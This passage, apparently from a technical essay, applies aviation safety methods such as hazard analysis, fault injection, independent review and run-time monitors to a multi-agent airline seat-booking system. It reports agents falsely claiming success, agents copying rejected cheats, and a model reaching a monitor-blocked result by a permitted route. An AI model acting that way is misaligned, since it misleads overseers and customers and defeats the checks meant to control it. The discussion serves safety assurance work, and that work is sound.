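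In the fourth step, engineers identify why the agent might book 17E. The summary may have left out her condition, or the agent may have misread it. The provider may have introduced a model that takes such summaries more literally. If she uses a personal agent, it may have overstated what she would accept. All four causes lead to the same safety constraint, that `update_seat` must reject any seat the customer has not confirmed. Engineers can impose this constraint without knowing which cause is most likely.

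The constraint does not help with the first row, because no call reaches the tool. For that case, ordinary code could end every conversation by showing the customer the seat in the booking record.

To use STPA, engineers must be able to list the controllers and what each can do. They can do this for the airline workflow, which has four handoffs and two tool calls. The 2025 framework paper estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratio, the airline workflow's six control actions would have 24 unsafe control actions and 96 loss scenarios. The ten public workflows that Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested have 106 allowed tools and handoffs, which would give about 1,700 loss scenarios. The framework uses language models for the repetitive parts of this work.

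Listing the actions is much harder if an agent can write and run its own programs, because "run a program" is a single control action that could be unsafe in unlimited ways. Replies to customers pose a similar problem, because a reply can lead someone to do something dangerous.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system whose language models call other software. One of the control actions it examines is data scientists modifying the models, so the analysis also covers people around the system. The researchers used language models to work through the checklist of unsafe actions, and found them effective at exploring problems systematically.

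*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out safety analyses. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The analysis found hazards such as an unrecorded call to the model and a report sent out with unresolved validation errors. These hazards come from how the parts interact, so a test of the model alone would miss them.

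### Tracing requirements to checks and tests

STPA produces a set of requirements, each linked to a hazard and a loss. Traceability extends these links to the code that implements each requirement and the tests that check it. It relies on someone being able to say what each part of the implementation is for.

An agent system meets this condition only in some places. Engineers can trace the rule about confirmed seats to a few lines in `update_seat` and to the tests of those lines. The FAA notes that a learned implementation breaks such links, because nobody can derive a network's weights from the higher-level requirements.

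Instructions in English are harder to classify. A line telling the agent to ask for the desired seat is clearly meant to serve a requirement, but it does so only if it has the intended effect. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh deleted agents' instructions, their tests sometimes showed no change in tool calls or handoffs, so a reviewer cannot assume that each line controls the agent's actions.

Engineers can also trace test data to requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged every runway-sign image with conditions such as snow or dusk, and software counted the images for each requirement. The airline could similarly tag test conversations with the requirements they exercise. A count of zero for "customer attaches a condition" would reveal a gap that no coverage measure for a network could describe.

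Under EASA's concept paper, developers have another alternative to tracing behaviour to requirements. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, they can show that an output occurred within the conditions they had declared the system could handle. This works well for conditions such as visibility or distance, but the airline would first need a reliable way to tell whether a message falls within the declared conditions.

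### Adding agents in stages

Engineers who add one component at a time assume that the parts they have already tested will behave as before. This is usually true of ordinary code but often false for agents, because each new agent adds text for the others to read, and an agent's failure rate can depend heavily on which agent it works with.

Staged integration still helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but they have to repeat more of the earlier tests. If all the agents read the whole conversation, adding a fifth agent means testing all five. Building a five-agent system this way takes 15 rounds of agent tests (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), compared with five if the earlier results remained valid. Engineers can avoid some of the repetition by passing only structured data between agents, such as a list of acceptable seats.

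Aviation regulators also recommend introducing AI in stages of increasing risk. The FAA suggests gaining experience with functions whose failure has minor effects, and with experimental aircraft and small drones, before moving to more critical uses. The altitude adviser fits this plan. An airline could likewise let its agents answer questions for some months before letting them propose seats and, later, change seat assignments.

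This approach assumes that experience at one stage is relevant to the next. Months of answering questions may show which phrasings the agents misread, and that knowledge would matter at every later stage. But those months would show little about how the agents use a tool they have not yet been given. If the provider replaces the model between stages, part of the experience no longer applies.

### Injecting faults at the boundary

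In fault injection, engineers make a component fail and watch how the rest of the system responds. They need to know how the component might fail and be able to recognise an acceptable response. The FAA warns that it may be impossible to know how a learned component might fail, because its abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

Engineers can avoid this problem by injecting harmful actions without asking what would cause them. Suppose a customer has confirmed seat 14C on an aircraft with 30 rows of six seats. A test program replaces the seat-booking agent and calls `update_seat` for all 180 seats. The tool should accept the call for 14C and reject the other 179. The program then repeats the calls with another passenger's confirmation number, and the tool should reject them all. The test takes seconds and covers every seat an agent could request, whatever the reason.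 Zheng and Yang tested their authorisation controls this way.

Testing how the agents themselves respond to a fault is harder. Engineers can shorten a summary, insert a false claim of success or plant a teammate's cheat, and such tests can reveal serious weaknesses, as Vaid's did. But the resulting failure rates apply only to the particular faults tested. Someone also has to judge each response, because automatic checks can accept an invented answer, as they did in the malformed-data test.

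### Independent reviewers and incident records

Independent review works if reviewers can understand what they are checking and tend to make different mistakes from the author. DO-178C requires more of it for more critical software. At Level A, 16 of the 23 objectives in the runway-sign study require a check by someone other than the developer, while none do at Level C.

People can review an agent system's code, tool permissions, hazard analysis and instructions in the usual way, although nobody can read the weights. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A model that drafts the airline's test plan could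 be exempt if an engineer checks every line, but agents that change seats would need qualification if staff read only one conversation in ten.

Using a second language model as the reviewer makes the review less independent, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks. A reviewer also needs to be able to withhold bad work from other agents, since some of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected.

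Incident records rely on someone noticing the failure, the record containing enough to explain it, and the lesson still applying to the system afterwards. They can reveal failures too rare for testing to find. If the airline handles 2,000 conversations a day, a failure that affects one in 10,000 will occur about every five days.

Noticing the failure is often the hardest part. Advani found that agents often claim success after failing, so a customer might not complain until she boarded the aircraft. Explaining a failure should be easier than with human staff, because software can store every message and tool call. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes two hazards that would spoil such a record: an unlogged call to the model, and outputs silently attributed to different model versions.

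After an incident, engineers can add the failed conversation to the test set and its cause to the hazard analysis. The FAA treats in-service monitoring as part of an aircraft's continuing safety programme and requires new assurance for every retrained version of a model. If the airline responds by editing an instruction, it has to check whether the edit prevents similar failures and whether it causes others. A constraint in `update_seat` is more durable because it stays in place when the model changes.

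### A monitor that can stop the system

A run-time monitor watches a system in service and stops it or withholds its output when it detects danger. It can be much simpler than the system it watches, because it only has to recognise unacceptable actions. The danger must be detectable in the monitor's data, the monitor's failures must be independent of the system's, the monitor must act before the harm occurs, and stopping the system must itself be safe.

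The check on confirmed seats meets these conditions because it compares two values, doesn't involve a model, and runs before the tool changes the record. In the most similar published trial, by Xiao and colleagues, contracts on tool calls blocked almost all the forbidden tasks and few of the permitted ones.

A closer copy of the runway-sign design would run two seat-booking agents and have a monitor block the booking when they choose different seats. Suppose each agent picks a wrong seat on 5% of requests. If they never err on the same request, the monitor catches every error and blocks 10% of requests. If they pick the same wrong seat on 2.5% of requests and their other errors fall on different requests, the monitor blocks 5% of requests, and 2.5% still end with a wrong booking.

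If both agents read the same summary, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Given only "She is fine with moving", both might reasonably choose 17E, the nearest free seat. The two runway-sign networks also share an input, but theirs comes from a camera and image-processing software that engineers can certify by traditional methods, while the agents' summary comes from another language model. Giving one agent the customer's own words would make the comparison more useful.

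Stopping is also less safe for some agent tasks. If the runway-sign monitor withholds an answer, the crew can look out of the window. If a monitor stops an agent after it has cancelled a flight but before it has booked the replacement, the customer has no flight. Developers can prevent this by combining the two steps into one tool call that either completes both or changes nothing. In a hospital, a monitor that blocks a prescription change has to alert someone, because the patient may need the new drug.

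Unlike a sign classifier, an agent may also find a permitted route to the result the monitor was meant to prevent, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the basic economy tickets. The monitor therefore has to check for that result at every tool that could produce it.

EASA's concept paper goes further for systems that work without direct human supervision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal for an independent oversight system that does the job of a human supervisor. If such a system had to judge whether a conversation was going well, it would probably need a language model. It would then no longer be a simple monitor, and its operator would have to measure how often the model was wrong.

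### Do results for small classifiers extend to agents?

One objection is that aviation's results come from small, fixed networks with a single job, and so tell us little about general agents. The aviation texts support this caution. The first edition of ED-324 stops at Level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude components at Levels A and B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report dated June 2026 on work done from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

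The runway-sign system met 14 objectives directly, but eight of them depend heavily on the task because they need labelled examples that represent the conditions of use. Five of the eight rest on testing the networks, and three on checking the test cases, procedures and results. For the signs, the developers could list airports, weather, times of day and distances, and every image had a correct label. The airline cannot list everything a customer might write, and testers may disagree about the right response. Three other objectives concern reviews of written requirements, which work just as well for an agent system. The last three rely on treating the trained network as the software's design.

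Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that a machine-learning model responds consistently to similar inputs. Even image networks don't always do this, as Pei and colleagues showed with the steering network that failed on a darker copy of a photograph. With agents, it is also harder to tell which inputs are similar.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* develops a safety argument for a neural network at aviation's highest assurance level, including requirements that address the risks of a component whose behaviour engineers cannot predict or control. The argument covers only supervised learning, but the report suggests that it "may be adaptable to other AI techniques".

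Such an extension is most plausible for requirements on the code around the model. A check that rejects unconfirmed seats works the same way whether the request comes from a small classifier or a general agent, as long as the agent cannot bypass it. The objection is much stronger against reusing aviation's evidence about the networks' accuracy, or assuming that two agents will make different mistakes. An agent that only proposes seats, and leaves the customer to book one with a button, is in a similar position to the altitude adviser. If the same agent could change a prescription with no further check, most of the assurance would have to come from evidence about the agent itself, which the aviation studies do little to provide.
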